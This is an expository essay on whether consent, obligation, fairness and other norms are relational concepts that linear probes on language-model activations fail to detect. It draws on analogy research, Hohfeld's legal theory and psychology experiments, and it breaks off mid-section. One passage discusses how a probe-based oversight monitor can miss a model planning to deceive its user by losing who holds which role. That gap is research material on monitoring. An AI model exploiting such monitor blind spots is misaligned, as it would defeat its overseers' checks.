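# Are norms and values relational concepts that linear probes cannot capture?

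## What the question asks

Researchers try to locate concepts inside large language models, including norms and values such as consent, obligation and fairness. They often use a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies the numbers in a model's internal state by fixed weights, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A tool this simple may be unable to capture some concepts, because whether they apply depends on who stands in which relation to whom.

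Suppose that Ana owns a room and consents to Ben entering it. Now suppose instead that Ben consents to Ben's own entry into Ana's room. The people, the room and the act are the same, and in both cases somebody consents. Yet Ben may enter only when the consent is Ana's, unless he has some other right to be there. Written as predicates, the two cases are:

- OWN(Ana, room) and CONSENT(Ana, ENTER(Ben, room))
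- OWN(Ana, room) and CONSENT(Ben, ENTER(Ben, room))

The consenter is a role, meaning a place in a relation, and Ana or Ben is its filler. A binding records which filler occupies which role. Two descriptions like these, with the same participants in different roles, make a role-swapped pair. A bag of concepts records only that Ana, Ben, a room, ownership, consent and entry are all present, so it fits both descriptions equally well. Knowing who consents is not enough either, because the consent counts only if the consenter is also the owner (or acts with the owner's authority). A requirement that the same individual fill two roles is a matching condition. Ben's consent to his own entry does not meet this one, because he is the consenter and the person entering, not the consenter and the owner.

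### Attributes, relations and roles

The word "relational" here comes from the psychology of analogy. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) tried to explain why people accept some comparisons between things that have little in common. For example, a battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power other things. The comparison works even though batteries and reservoirs differ in size, shape, colour and substance.

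Gentner's theory represents knowledge as predicates that apply to objects. An attribute takes one argument, as in LARGE(x), and a relation takes two or more, as in COLLIDE(x, y). Gentner calls a relation higher-order if it takes whole propositions as arguments, as in CAUSE[COLLIDE(x, y), STRIKE(y, z)], where one event causes another. Consent in the running example also has this form, because one of its arguments is the proposition that Ben enters the room.

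In Gentner's account, people understand an analogy by matching the objects in two situations, dropping the objects' attributes and trying to carry over the relations between them. When someone compares the hydrogen atom to the solar system, the nucleus corresponds to the sun and the electron to a planet. The hearer concludes that the electron revolves around the nucleus, but not that the nucleus is yellow like the sun. Some relations carry over better than others. The sun is hotter and more massive than a planet, but only the difference in mass carries over, because mass belongs to a system of connected relations that also includes distance, attraction and revolution. Gentner named this preference for connected systems the systematicity principle.

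In a 1997 article in *American Psychologist*, Gentner and Markman gave two conditions for a consistent alignment between two situations. Each element of one situation may correspond to at most one element of the other, and where two relations match, their arguments must match as well. For example, the correct alignment for the analogy 1:3::3:9 pairs 1 with 3 and 3 with 9. The two 3s are identical, but they don't correspond to each other because they play different roles. Gentner and Markman call a case like this, where similar objects play different roles, a cross-mapping.

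These conditions sort the cases about Ana and Ben correctly. In a third situation, Chloe owns a bicycle and consents to Dev riding it. If riding and entering both count as using a thing, Ana's consent aligns with Chloe's, with Ana corresponding to Chloe, Ben to Dev, and the room to the bicycle. Ben's consent to his own entry does not align, because Chloe would have to correspond to Ana as owner and to Ben as consenter, which the one-to-one condition forbids. Counting shared objects and attributes, however, would make the two room cases nearly identical and the bicycle case different from both.

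Gentner notes that the distinction between attributes and relations describes how people construe a situation and is not logically required. Anyone can replace a relation R(a, b, c) with a one-place predicate Q(x) that is true exactly when R(a, b, c) is true. For example, "Ana, who owns the room, consents to Ben entering it" could become a single property of the situation, such as being an authorised entry. So even if people think of consent as a relation, another system might store an attribute for whether the entry is authorised.

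The theory extends from analogies to ordinary categories. *Relational Categories* (Gentner and Kurtz, 2004) contrasts entity categories such as tulip and camel, whose members share many intrinsic properties, with relational categories such as barrier, gift and enemy, whose members share a pattern of relations. A bridge, for example, may connect two river banks or two generations. Relational categories are common. In informal ratings of the 100 most frequent nouns in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts, about half were relational.

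Gentner and Kurtz divide relational categories into schema categories, which name a whole system of relations, and role categories, which name a place within one. Robbery is a schema category, and thief, goods and victim are its role categories. Their other examples of schema categories include betrayal and slavery, so this research included morally loaded concepts from early on, although its aim was a general theory of categories. Similarly, consent is a schema category, while guest and trespasser are role categories. Ben is a guest when Ana consents and a trespasser when only he does, even though nothing about Ben himself has changed.

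They also distinguish relational categories from thematic groupings, such as the things that go with a trip to the cinema. A ticket, popcorn and a date all have different roles in the outing and nothing else in common. "Ticket" is a true role category, because a ticket always entitles its holder to attend something. The difference matters when looking for consent inside a language model, because a detector that responds to every passage about permission, refusal and asking first has found a thematic grouping. It would respond to both cases about Ana's room.

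### Linear probes and directions

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text it holds a list of numbers, called an activation. Researchers usually read the activation from the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its own output. A linear probe turns the activation h into a score:

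w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

Here d is the length of the list, w holds one fixed weight for each number, and b is a constant that sets the threshold. A score above zero counts as a yes. To train a probe for consent, a researcher collects passages with and without valid consent, records the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two groups, then checks the result on fresh passages. For a choice among several answers, a matrix W with one row of weights per answer replaces w. Geometrically, the weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an activation lies along it.

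Linear probing is about a decade old. In 2016, as *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) recounts, Alain and Bengio showed that features such as the presence of cats or dogs become easier for a linear classifier to extract in the deeper layers of vision models. The success of linear probing encouraged a broader idea, the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode concepts as directions in the space of activations. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the phrase's current popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and adopts a distinction from Smith's 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. In the weak form of the hypothesis, networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, while in the strong form they represent all or nearly all of them this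 way.

Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, and later remarked that *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* would have been a better title with "is wrong". Counterexamples to the strong form have since accumulated. Lee and colleagues list models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. They also list models in which relations that appear often in the training text, such as country and capital, have a linear form, while rarer ones, such as company and chief executive, do not. The weak form is compatible with all of these examples, but it cannot be used to predict whether consent has a direction, because a model with a direction for the sentiment of film reviews may not have one for valid permission.

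For this reason Lee and colleagues want every claim of linearity tied to one model, one place in the network, one feature and one set of test data. An experiment on a network trained on records of the board game Othello illustrates why. Linear probes were only 62 to 75 percent accurate at telling black discs from white ones. When researchers relabelled the same discs as "mine" and "yours", accuracy rose to 99 percent at the fourth of seven layers. Colour is an attribute of the disc itself, while "mine" and "yours" describe its relation to a player. In this network, linear probes therefore read the relational description much more accurately than the non-relational one.

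A probe can be very accurate even if the network does not use the information the probe finds. Lee and colleagues distinguish forming a representation from using it, and testing for use requires an intervention. Researchers can add a direction to the activation (steering) or remove one (ablation), then check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected.

### The argument in three claims

Put together, these ideas yield an argument against relying on linear probes to oversee how models handle norms:

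1. Norms and values are relational concepts.
2. Relational concepts need binding, which a linear probe cannot read.
3. Oversight built on linear probes therefore misses norms and values.

The argument is a composite. Different authors come close to different parts of it, and each claim can fail while the others stand.

In philosophy, the closest view to claim 1 is that of R. Jay Wallace, a moral philosopher at Berkeley. In a 2019 interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight*, Wallace gives the example of a promise to read a friend's manuscript. You now owe it to your friend to read it, and your friend has a claim against you. Wallace holds that all of interpersonal morality has this two-sided structure, including what people owe to strangers and to future generations. He criticizes the main rival theories as "monadic" because they treat moral norms as reasons for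 an agent, with no matching entitlement for anyone else. A review of his book *The Moral Nexus* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes this version of the relational view as contentious.

Wallace and Gentner use "relational" in slightly different senses. Wallace's thesis is about whom a duty is owed to, and Gentner's theory is about the form in which people represent a situation. A duty owed to someone has at least two places to fill, so the philosophical thesis lends some support to the psychological one but does not establish it. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) uses the word in a third sense, for norms that vary with the type of relationship between the parties. Claim 1 uses Gentner's sense. It would be false if some important values were attributes. For example, if suffering is bad in whoever undergoes it, a detector of suffering may not need information about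 who did what to whom. Claim 2 could still be true of consent.

For the difficulty with binding, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, offer a simple picture. If a network represents a scene by adding a vector for "duck" to a vector for "capybara", then a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck get the same representation. The trouble here comes from the code. Let h₁ be the activation for Ana's consent and h₂ the activation for Ben's. The constant b cancels, and the difference between the two scores is

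w·(h₁ − h₂)

If the network has kept only a bag of concepts, h₁ equals h₂ and the difference is zero for every choice of w. A more powerful probe would also fail, because its two inputs would be identical. If h₁ and h₂ differ at all, some set of weights separates this pair, but it is harder to find weights that also work for other owners, visitors and kinds of property.

Whether such weights exist depends on how the network stores bindings. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a scheme that stores an ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are fixed matrices that mark the two places, so swapping x and y changes the result. Under mild assumptions, a weighted sum can also recover the order, because the inner product of the stored vector with Av shows whether the feature v is in the place marked by A. If A marks the consenter and v stands for Ana, a linear probe with weights Av detects that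 Ana consents. This is a direct exception to claim 2 as worded, but it covers only whether a particular person fills a particular role. Detecting whether the consenter and the owner are the same person, whoever that is, is harder, and proofs about linear separability bear on it.

*A Bag of Concepts?* (Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues, 2026) states claim 2 most explicitly. It considers the tensor product representation, which multiplies the vector for each role by the vector for its filler and adds up the results. According to the paper, reading a role back from this representation takes a classifier that multiplies activation values together, which a linear probe cannot do. But the paper also reports evidence against a general version of the claim: linear probes recovered almost perfectly, from the residual streams of three language models, whether a noun named the doer or the receiver of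 an action. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) adds further evidence against it, with working linear probes for the subject, verb and object of a sentence that were built from tensor product representations.

*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) argues that transformers pass information between their parts through linear steps, so any feature that a later part decodes through such a step must occupy the same linear subspace in every context. If a model decodes "valid consent" in this way, a linear probe should be able to find it. The argument leaves open whether a given model forms that feature. Gentner's remark about one-place predicates is relevant here, because earlier layers are not linear and could compare the consenter with the owner, then write the result into the residual stream as a single quantity. The concept would still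 be relational, but the probe would only have to read off the result. Claim 2 therefore conflates what a concept is like with what a network has already computed by the point where the probe reads it.

Claim 3 concerns a practice that some people already advocate. *How post training shapes legal representations* describes an attempt to find legal principles from United States Supreme Court opinions in the activations of open models, with better oversight as one possible use. The abstract for the Fields Institute talk *Feature learning, alignment and the linear representation hypothesis* makes a much broader claim, nearly the opposite of claim 3, that fixed vectors can be used to detect and guide model behaviour toward "almost any desired concept".

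Dawlah and colleagues again come closest to asserting the claim. They argue that most propositions relevant to safety are relational. In their example, a model planning to deceive the user involves the same concepts as a user planning to deceive the model, but only the first should alarm an overseer. They also found that one proposed monitor, which reads only a small part of the residual stream, loses the information about who has which role. But a linear probe on the full stream could still recover it, so their warning applies to that monitor, not to linear probes in general.

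Claim 3 does not follow from claims 1 and 2. A probe that cannot detect bindings might still catch most violations through cues that tend to accompany them, such as protest or concealment. Claim 3 could also be true when claim 2 is false. If every mention of consent in the training passages is a mention of the owner's consent, a probe can score perfectly on them by learning to detect the mention alone. It will then classify Ben's entry as permitted when only Ben has consented to it, even if Ana's lack of consent is fully readable from the activation.

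## Conceptual analysis: are consent, obligation and fairness relations?

Claim 1 is that norms and values are relational concepts. For many of these concepts, lawyers and philosophers have worked out how many parties are involved and what must be true of those parties. Norms and values need separate treatment. A norm requires, permits or forbids something, while a value is a respect in which things can be good or bad. Consent and obligation belong with the norms, welfare and pain with the values, and fairness can belong with either.

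### Consent

The philosopher Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, offers a sentence about consent that mentions three people: "Sylvia consented to your telling Meredith her secret." Sylvia is the consenter, you are the recipient, and the act is your telling Meredith the secret. As a predicate, this is:

CONSENT(Sylvia, you, TELL(you, Meredith, secret))

The shorter form for Ana and Ben, CONSENT(Ana, ENTER(Ben, room)), includes the recipient only as part of the act. Thompson's sentence shows why the recipient should have a separate place in the relation. Sylvia's consent changes what you may do, but Meredith is only part of what you may now do. In a companion example, Sylvia consents to your turning right even though this might kill her, and Thompson remarks that Meredith has the same position as the road to the right.

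Thompson describes consent as an act of mind, a state of the consenting person's will. Other philosophers think that the person must also communicate it. On either view, consent is a three-place relation between the person who consents, the person who acts and the act.

The predicate does not settle whether the consent counts. If the secret belongs to someone else, Sylvia can agree to your telling it, but her agreement doesn't release you from a duty to keep quiet. Property law makes the missing condition explicit. The American jurist Hohfeld (1913), in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning*, considers a landowner, X, who has a right that Y stay off the land. If X gives Y a licence to enter, Y gains a privilege, which in Hohfeld's terms means that Y no longer has a duty to stay off. Someone who can change a legal relation by choosing to do so has a legal power.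 Valid consent by c to r's doing a therefore needs two things:

CONSENT(c, r, a) and POWER(c, r, a)

Here POWER(c, r, a) means that c can release r from a duty not to do a. The c is repeated because the person who consents must be the person with the power. The r and a must also match, since Ana's consent to Ben entering her room does not cover Dev entering it or Ben moving in.

Writing the condition with POWER also covers people who act with the owner's authority. Hohfeld notes that one person can give another the legal powers of an agent, such as the power to convey property. A letting agent may be able to admit Ben without owning the property, and a test for the owner's consent alone would wrongly classify Ben as a trespasser.

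Some conditions on consent, such as age, are attributes of one person rather than relations between people. For a contract between A and B, Hohfeld lists an offer by A and an acceptance by B, but also that each has reached a certain age. A detector could therefore learn to reject a child's agreement without representing who agreed to what with whom, and it could score well on a test set in which most invalid cases involve children.

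### Obligation

Hohfeld thought that lawyers used the word "right" for four different things. He paired each of them with the position that another person must then be in, and called the members of a pair correlatives. Hohfeld suggests "claim" as a synonym for a right in the strict sense. Applied to Ana's room, the pairs are:

| Ana has | Ben has | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| a claim | a duty | Ben must stay out, and he owes this to Ana |
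| a privilege | no claim | Ana may enter, and Ben has no right that she stay out |
| a power | a liability | Ana can end Ben's duty by consenting |
| an immunity | a disability | Ben cannot end his own duty by consenting |

The last row explains why Ben's consent to his own entry has no effect. The second row concerns permission, which involves two people even though it appears to involve only one, as another of Hohfeld's examples shows. If X owns a salad and contracts with Y, but not with A, never to eat it, then X has no privilege of eating it as regards Y but still has one as regards A. The question "May X eat the salad?" therefore has no complete answer until someone names the other party.

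A claim and its correlative duty are a single relation. Thompson compares them to "kisses" and "is kissed by", which differ only in the order of the terms. This suggests that any detector of obligation should give the same output for "Ana has a claim against Ben that he stay out" and "Ben has a duty to Ana to stay out", although the sentences begin with different people. It should give a different output for "Ben has a claim against Ana that she stay out".

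Philosophers call a duty directed if one person owes it to another. Thompson sets judgements about directed duties, which he calls bipolar, beside monadic ones that leave the other person out:

- "X wronged Y by doing A" and "X did wrong in doing A"
- "X has a duty to Y to do A" and "X has a duty to do A"
- "X has a right against Y to do A" and "X has a right to do A"

Thompson argues that the bipolar form is more specific than a relation with two places. "Everest is taller than McKinley" relates two mountains, but it involves no obligation between them. In law, he contrasts a private lawsuit, in which the plaintiff complains that the defendant wronged her, with a criminal verdict of "guilty", which expresses a property of one person. Any victim of the crime comes in only as part of what the defendant did, and Thompson notes that rare birds or old buildings could occupy the same position.

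An account of obligation can miss something important if it leaves out whom the duty is owed to. John Rawls derives the duty to keep a promise from a general duty to follow fair practices from which one benefits. Thompson cites an objection by A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon that this gives everybody in the practice an equal complaint about a broken promise, and so does not explain why the breach wrongs the promisee in particular.

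The legal philosopher Joseph Raz defines a right, roughly, as an interest of one person that is sufficient reason for holding another to a duty. Thompson does not reject this definition, but he doubts that it removes the relation between the two people. He compares it with Leibniz's paraphrase of "Paris is the lover of Helen" as "Paris loves, and by that very fact Helen is loved". Each half of the paraphrase mentions one person, but "by that very fact" still connects them, just as Raz's definition connects one person's interest to another's duty. Thompson's argument also applies to attempts to build consent or obligation out of attributes of the separate parties, because something still has to record how those attributes are connected.

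Thompson observes that if a directed duty is always owed to Sylvia, it becomes an ordinary monadic duty, which each agent either has or lacks. The linear probe that detects whether Ana in particular is the consenter is similar. A relational concept can thus act like an attribute in a data set where the same party always fills one role.

### Duties with no claimant

Not all duties seem to be directed. De Kenessey (2019) observes that most wrongs have a victim and that exceptions are hard to think of. He tentatively offers the obligations to give to charity and to recycle as examples. Thompson suggests that someone who answers an unjustly intrusive question with a lie may not wrong the questioner, but has still done something shameful. Vallentyne's *Distributive Justice* similarly distinguishes duties to someone from duties with respect to someone, which may be impersonal.

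Such cases are a problem for Wallace, who holds that all interpersonal duties are owed to someone. Rahul Kumar's review of Wallace's *The Moral Nexus* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the example of global poverty. Affluent people have a duty to help, but they may choose how and whom, so no particular poor person seems able to demand the help. Wallace replies that each person in need has a claim against each affluent person, but only to a fair share of the common effort. Kumar finds it implausible that someone who contributes nothing wrongs all those people. He agrees that they can hold that person accountable, but thinks they can do so without any of them having been wronged.

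Kumar also discusses a woman who could take a safe drug for six months before conceiving and so greatly reduce the risk that her child will have serious impairments. If she conceives now, the child she has would not have existed had she waited, so it is hard to say that she has wronged this child. Kumar suggests that the objection to her choice may still concern how she relates to her future child, even if nobody can be the claimant.

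Another objection is that people need some earlier connection before they can owe each other anything. Wallace raises it himself in the Blog of the APA interview, and grants that morality plausibly first emerged within families and tribes. But he rejects the requirement, because stepping on a stranger's gouty toe surely wrongs her. The University of Passau notice *Neuerscheinung zur deliberativen Signifikanz moralischer Pflichten* summarises a later article by the philosopher Lukas Naegeli, which raises serious objections to both the scope and the explanatory power of the relational approach.

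These disputes weaken Wallace's thesis more than they weaken claim 1. An undirected duty still relates an agent to an act, and the act may involve other people. "I did wrong in that I lied to you" is monadic in Thompson's sense, but it describes an act with a liar and a listener, and swapping them changes who did wrong. Recycling is a weaker case for claim 1 because no one could confuse the roles of the agent and the bottle.

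### Fairness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* uses a pie to illustrate comparative and noncomparative justice. The size of the slice John is due normally depends on how many other people have a claim to the pie and which principle governs the sharing, which makes this a case of comparative justice. If somebody has already promised John the whole pie, justice is noncomparative, because facts about John are enough to determine what he is due. The distinction comes from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who published an article on noncomparative justice in 1974. 王 and 刘 (2019), in *比较性还是内在性*, observe that the distinction now tends to appear as a conflict between equality and desert.

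A division can be unfair even if each share is acceptable alone. Suppose Ana and Ben do the same work, and pay of 50 is enough to live on. If we list Ana's pay first, the divisions (60, 60) and (90, 90) treat them equally, while (60, 90) and (90, 60) do not. Both have enough to live on in all four cases. Pay of 60 is fair beside another 60 but unfair beside 90, so inspecting each share separately cannot reveal the unfairness. This is like a matching condition, except that the amounts have to match instead of the people.

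The comparative and noncomparative standards can also conflict. In Vallentyne's example, two people are each due 90. The division (89, 90) gives them almost everything they are due and (0, 0) gives them nothing, but a purely comparative standard ranks (0, 0) higher because it is equal. Vallentyne considers such a standard highly plausible as an account of comparative fairness when everyone is due the same, but says that nobody defends it as a full account of what people are due. A researcher who labels examples for a fairness probe therefore has to choose between the two standards.

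Whether judging fairness requires information about roles depends on whether people are due the same amount. If Ana and Ben are due the same, the divisions (60, 90) and (90, 60) are equally unfair, so knowing the two amounts is enough. But suppose Ana is due 100 and Ben 50. Vallentyne defines one version of comparative fairness as giving people the same proportion of what they are due. By this definition, (80, 40) is fair because each gets 80 percent, while (40, 80) is unfair because Ana gets 40 percent and Ben 160 percent. Both divisions contain the same amounts, so judging them requires knowing who gets which.

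Noncomparative justice still involves relations. John can claim the whole pie because somebody promised it to him, and a promise has two parties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also argues that injustice needs an agent who contributed to it, so a talented person's early death from cancer is unjust only metaphorically. Even the purest noncomparative principles, which hold that each person should have enough, usually imply that someone ought to provide it.

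Desert is harder to classify, because what someone deserves can be comparative when the ground for deserving it is not, and vice versa. A worker may deserve a living wage or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, "twice what B is getting". The ground for deserving something may be effort or being the best student in a class. According to Hurka (2014), in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic*, Samuel Scheffler holds that what a person deserves depends only on facts about that person, whereas Hurka thinks that desert has comparative aspects too.

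Some principles compare whole distributions. Leximin, a rule that Vallentyne attributes to Rawls, gives priority to the worst-off position, then the second worst, and so on. It prefers (2, 4) to (1, 900), even though the second total is much larger. Whether (2, 4) is the just choice therefore depends on which alternatives are available, and a description of the division alone does not include them. The fairness of a coin toss depends on the procedure, but the result shows only who won.

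### Values that look like attributes

Vallentyne distinguishes a deontic conception of justice, which permits some things and forbids others, from an axiological one, which ranks things as more or less just. Justice is a norm on the first conception and a value on the second. Both are relational when they involve comparing people's shares. Other values fit claim 1 less well.

Pain is the clearest example, since a headache seems bad because of how it feels to the person who has it. A retributivist might object that a wrongdoer's deserved suffering isn't bad, which would make the badness of suffering depend on what the sufferer did to others. But few people would apply this view to headaches.

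Whether welfare is a relation depends on the theory of welfare. Vallentyne mentions three interpretations: happiness, the satisfaction of preferences, and a more objective quality of life that may include knowledge or friendship. Happiness looks like an attribute. The satisfaction of preferences requires a match between what a person wants and how the world is, and friendship requires another person. But once a philosopher assigns each person a level of welfare, as in (89, 90), each level is a single number for a single person.

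Purity is also hard to classify as either an attribute or a relation. "This water is pure" names an attribute, and "she has a pure heart" may too. But people often regard something as impure because of what has touched it. Relationship regulation theory, a psychological account that explains moral motives by types of social relationship, also connects purity with protecting a group.

A virtue belongs to one person, as an attribute does, but some virtues concern how that person treats others. Thompson follows Aristotle in treating justice as a virtue directed toward another person, and adds that it is not the only virtue. Honesty can be at stake even when nobody is wronged, as in a lie to an intrusive questioner, but an honest person is still one who deals with others in a certain way. In this respect "honest" is like "carnivore", which Gentner and Kurtz class as relational even though it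 applies to one animal, because a carnivore eats other animals. Courage in facing an illness and moderation in drinking are closer to pure attributes.

Norms can also involve values. Ben's pain may be an attribute of Ben, but the rule that Ana must not hurt him concerns CAUSE(Ana, PAIN(Ben)), which has one role for the person who causes the pain and another for the person who feels it. A detector of suffering could therefore be good at flagging pain and still be unable to tell the aggressor from the victim.

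### Three senses of "relational"

The evidence so far concerns the logical form of the concepts. Claims about probes also depend on how a mind or network groups their instances and what it must store to apply them. It helps to give each idea its own name:

- A concept is relational in form if it has several argument places, as "owes" does. Directed duties are a special case.
- A concept is relational in grouping if people or other systems classify its instances by the relations they share. This is the sense of "relational concept" in Gentner's research.
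- A concept is binding-dependent if a system has to record who or what fills which role in order to apply it correctly.

A concept that can be written as a relation may still be processed as an attribute. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner notes that LARGE(x) implicitly compares x with a typical member of its class, so it could count as a two-place relation. But she predicts that people process it as an attribute, because the typical member is not part of the situation they are considering. By this test, "the sun is larger than a planet" is a relation in a discussion of the solar system, and "the sun is large for a star" is an attribute. Likewise, "Ben's pay is lower than Ana's" is a relation because it compares two people in the situation, while "Ben's pay is low" is an attribute because it compares his pay with a standard outside the situation.

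Gentner and Kurtz report that young children may describe a brother as a boy about 12 years old, or an uncle as a nice man with a pipe. "Uncle" has the same logical form for the child as for an adult, but the child sorts uncles by what they look like. Someone who likewise thought of a trespasser as a man who climbs fences at night would classify many trespassers correctly but miss Ben, who walks in through the door.

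Gentner and Kurtz write that the distinction between relational and entity categories "is better seen as a continuum". Cows are an entity category, but people also know relations among a cow's parts, such as that its food passes through several stomachs, and relations between cows and other things, such as that they eat grass and give milk to farmers. Norms may also fall at different points on this continuum, and the same norm may move along it as a person learns more.

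A concept can also be relational in form without depending on binding. OWN(Ana, room) has two places, but a room cannot own Ana, so a bag of concepts is enough to tell who owns what. In a scene with only two people, "Ana and Ben are siblings" means the same in either order. Similarly, when two people have an equal claim to equal pay, swapping their shares does not change whether the division is fair, as (60, 90) and (90, 60) showed. Even where the roles matter, a system may already have stored the answer as a single attribute, such as being an authorised entry.

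A value that is an attribute rather than a relation may still need binding, meaning a record of which attribute belongs to whom, when the question is whose pain or welfare is at stake. For example, "Ana is in pain and Ben is comfortable" contains two one-place attributes. Swapping the names changes whom to help, but an unordered list of Ana, Ben, pain and comfort is the same in both situations.

A bag of concepts can also lose the type of relation. Gentner (2016), in *Language as Cognitive Tool Kit*, notes that simple association connects a cow with its calf and with milk but does not record how they are connected, so it cannot show that a mare and its colt are more like the cow and calf than the cow and milk. In the example of Ana's room, a system would have to distinguish consenting to an entry from witnessing it or complaining about it, and also know who did each.

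The table below applies the three senses to the concepts in this section. The entries on grouping are predictions from the analysis, because only experiments can show how people sort cases. The entries on binding assume that no earlier step has stored the answer.

| Concept | Relational in form? | Relational in grouping? | Binding-dependent? | Where philosophers disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Yes: consenter, recipient, act | Probably | Yes | Whether consent is a state of mind or must be communicated |
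| Directed duty | Yes: agent, claimant, act | Probably | Yes | Whether undirected duties and interests can explain it |
| Undirected duty | Yes: agent and act | Varies with the act | If people could exchange roles in the act | Whether interpersonal morality contains any |
| Comparative fairness, same due | Yes | Probably | No, but both amounts are needed | How much equality matters to justice |
| Comparative fairness, different dues | Yes | Probably | Yes | Whether desert is comparative: Scheffler against Hurka |
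| Noncomparative justice | Usually: recipient and agent | Partly | Depends on the ground of the claim | Whether all justice is comparative |
| Honesty | One place for the trait, more for the acts | Partly | For judging acts, yes | Whether a lie can be wrong if it wrongs nobody |
| Welfare | Depends on the theory | Depends on the theory | For recording whose welfare it is | Happiness, preferences or objective goods |
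| Purity | Unclear | Unclear | If the source of contamination matters | Whether it is a state or a matter of contact and membership |
| Badness of pain | Apparently not | Probably not | For recording whose pain it is | Whether deserved pain is bad |

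## Experiments on how people learn and use relational concepts

Psychologists have studied how people learn, remember and apply relational concepts, mostly with everyday examples such as barrier and passenger, or with invented animals. The experiments in this section do not test consent or obligation. They show that people usually find relational categories harder than entity categories. This does not necessarily support claim 2, because a weighted sum can easily capture some categories that people find hard and cannot capture some that people learn easily.

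### Listing and remembering

Gentner and Kurtz describe an experiment in which they gave people four minutes to list as many members of a category as they could. Eight categories were relational, including trap, barrier, signal and shield, and eight were entity categories, including animal, fruit, vehicle and musical instrument. People listed an average of 23.2 examples for an entity category and 14.2 for a relational one, with average gaps between answers of 6.4 and 10.8 seconds. When new participants saw the most common examples and tried to say what the examples shared, they worked out the entity categories much more often than the relational ones.

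We would expect this if people search their memories by resemblance. An apple brings a pear to mind, but a fence does not look like many other barriers. Some people still listed barriers other than walls and fences, such as poverty and lack of education. In a small pilot study, Kurtz and Gentner also asked which categories a dog belongs to. It might belong to six or seven entity categories but could easily belong to dozens of relational ones.

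The listing result has other possible explanations. For example, people may know the names of more animals than traps. Psychologists also disagree about which categories are relational. In 1987, Barr and Caplan grouped vehicles with weapons and tools as things people understand through their relations to other things, but Kurtz and Gentner later counted vehicle as an entity category.

Relational nouns are also harder to remember. In *Context Sensitivity of Relational Nouns*, Asmuth and Gentner (2005) point out that someone fetching a tulip only needs to look for one, but someone fetching a thief must also check for a victim and stolen goods. They therefore suspected that the meaning of a relational noun depends more on the surrounding words than the meaning of an entity noun does. In one experiment, 72 students read phrases that joined an entity noun to a relational noun, such as "truck limitation".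 Twenty minutes later, they saw phrases with one word in red, paired with either its old partner or a new one, and judged whether they had read the red word before.

Asmuth and Gentner measured memory with d′, which compares correct recognitions with false alarms and is zero for someone who cannot tell old words from new. The average d′ was 1.66 for entity nouns, such as "truck", and 1.08 for relational nouns, such as "limitation". Pairing a noun with a different word the second time lowered the score for relational nouns from 1.26 to 0.91 but did not reliably change the score for entity nouns. A student might have understood "truck limitation" as a vehicle that is hard to park and "book limitation" as a boring story, so "limitation" would not seem familiar the second time. However, "limitation" is also more abstract than "truck", and the experiment did not separate the effects of abstractness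 and relational meaning.

### Learning from examples or from a rule

Relational meanings are hard to learn by observation alone. Gentner and Kurtz cite a 1999 experiment in which Gillette and colleagues showed adults silent videos of mothers talking to young children. A beep marked each point where the mother said a particular word, and the adults tried to guess the word. After six examples, they guessed 45 percent of the nouns but only 15 percent of the verbs, whose meanings centre on relations.

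Kloos and Sloutsky (2004), in *Are natural kinds psychologically distinct from nominal kinds?*, compared learning from examples with learning from a rule. They asked 61 five-year-olds to learn about Ziblets, invented animals with wings, tails and buttons. Some children saw 24 Ziblets one at a time, while others heard a rule and saw pictures of separate body parts but no whole animals. For half the children, many features of a Ziblet went together, so one with a dark body also had dark antennas, long wings and a long tail. For the other half, the only relation that mattered was how the number of buttons compared with the number of tails and wings.

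Kloos and Sloutsky found that whether children learned better from examples or from a rule depended on the category. They scored the children so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant perfect accuracy. When many features went together, 69 percent of the children who saw examples scored above 0.20, compared with 31 percent of those who heard the rule. When only one relation mattered, the figures were 23 percent with examples and 75 percent with the rule.

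Gentner and Kurtz cite this study as evidence that relational categories are easier to learn from a rule than from observation. But both kinds of Ziblet depended on relations among features, and no single feature identified either kind. Kloos and Sloutsky attribute the difference to how many relations indicated the same answer. In another experiment with adults, they kept the Ziblets whose features all went together but made each non-Ziblet break the pattern in only one place, so learners had to keep track of every relation. Their average score was 0.17 after seeing examples and 0.44 after hearing the rule.

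Kloos and Sloutsky (2008), in *What's Behind Different Kinds of Kinds*, turned this idea into a measure called statistical density:

D = 1 − H_within / H_between

H is entropy, a measure of variability. H_within is the entropy of the category's members, and H_between is the entropy of members and non-members together. Each is the sum of the variability of single features and of the relations between pairs of features. The relations count half as much because people notice them less easily.

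Suppose that all Ziblets are white circles and all other animals are black squares. Ziblets do not vary, so D is 1. Now suppose that Ziblets are white circles and black squares, and the other animals are black circles and white squares. Colour and shape each add 1 to both H_within and H_between. The relation between them adds 0.5 to H_within and 1 to H_between, so D is 1 − 2.5/3, or about 0.17. Dense categories have a D near 1 and sparse categories have a D near 0.

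Valid consent is probably a sparse category, because the people, places and acts vary widely and only a few conditions determine whether consent is valid. The closest parallel in these experiments is a category of Ziblets that had either many fingers and many buttons or few of both. Knowing only one of these numbers is not enough to classify a Ziblet, just as knowing who consents is not enough to judge whether the consent is valid without knowing who owns the room. Adults who heard the rule scored 0.58 on average, and those who only saw examples scored 0.11. This suggests that people would learn the conditions for valid consent better from an explanation than from examples.

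A linear probe would not necessarily have the same difficulty. The table shows four categories that Kloos and Sloutsky tested on four- and five-year-olds. The middle column shows whether a weighted sum of the features the researchers listed for an animal could identify the category.

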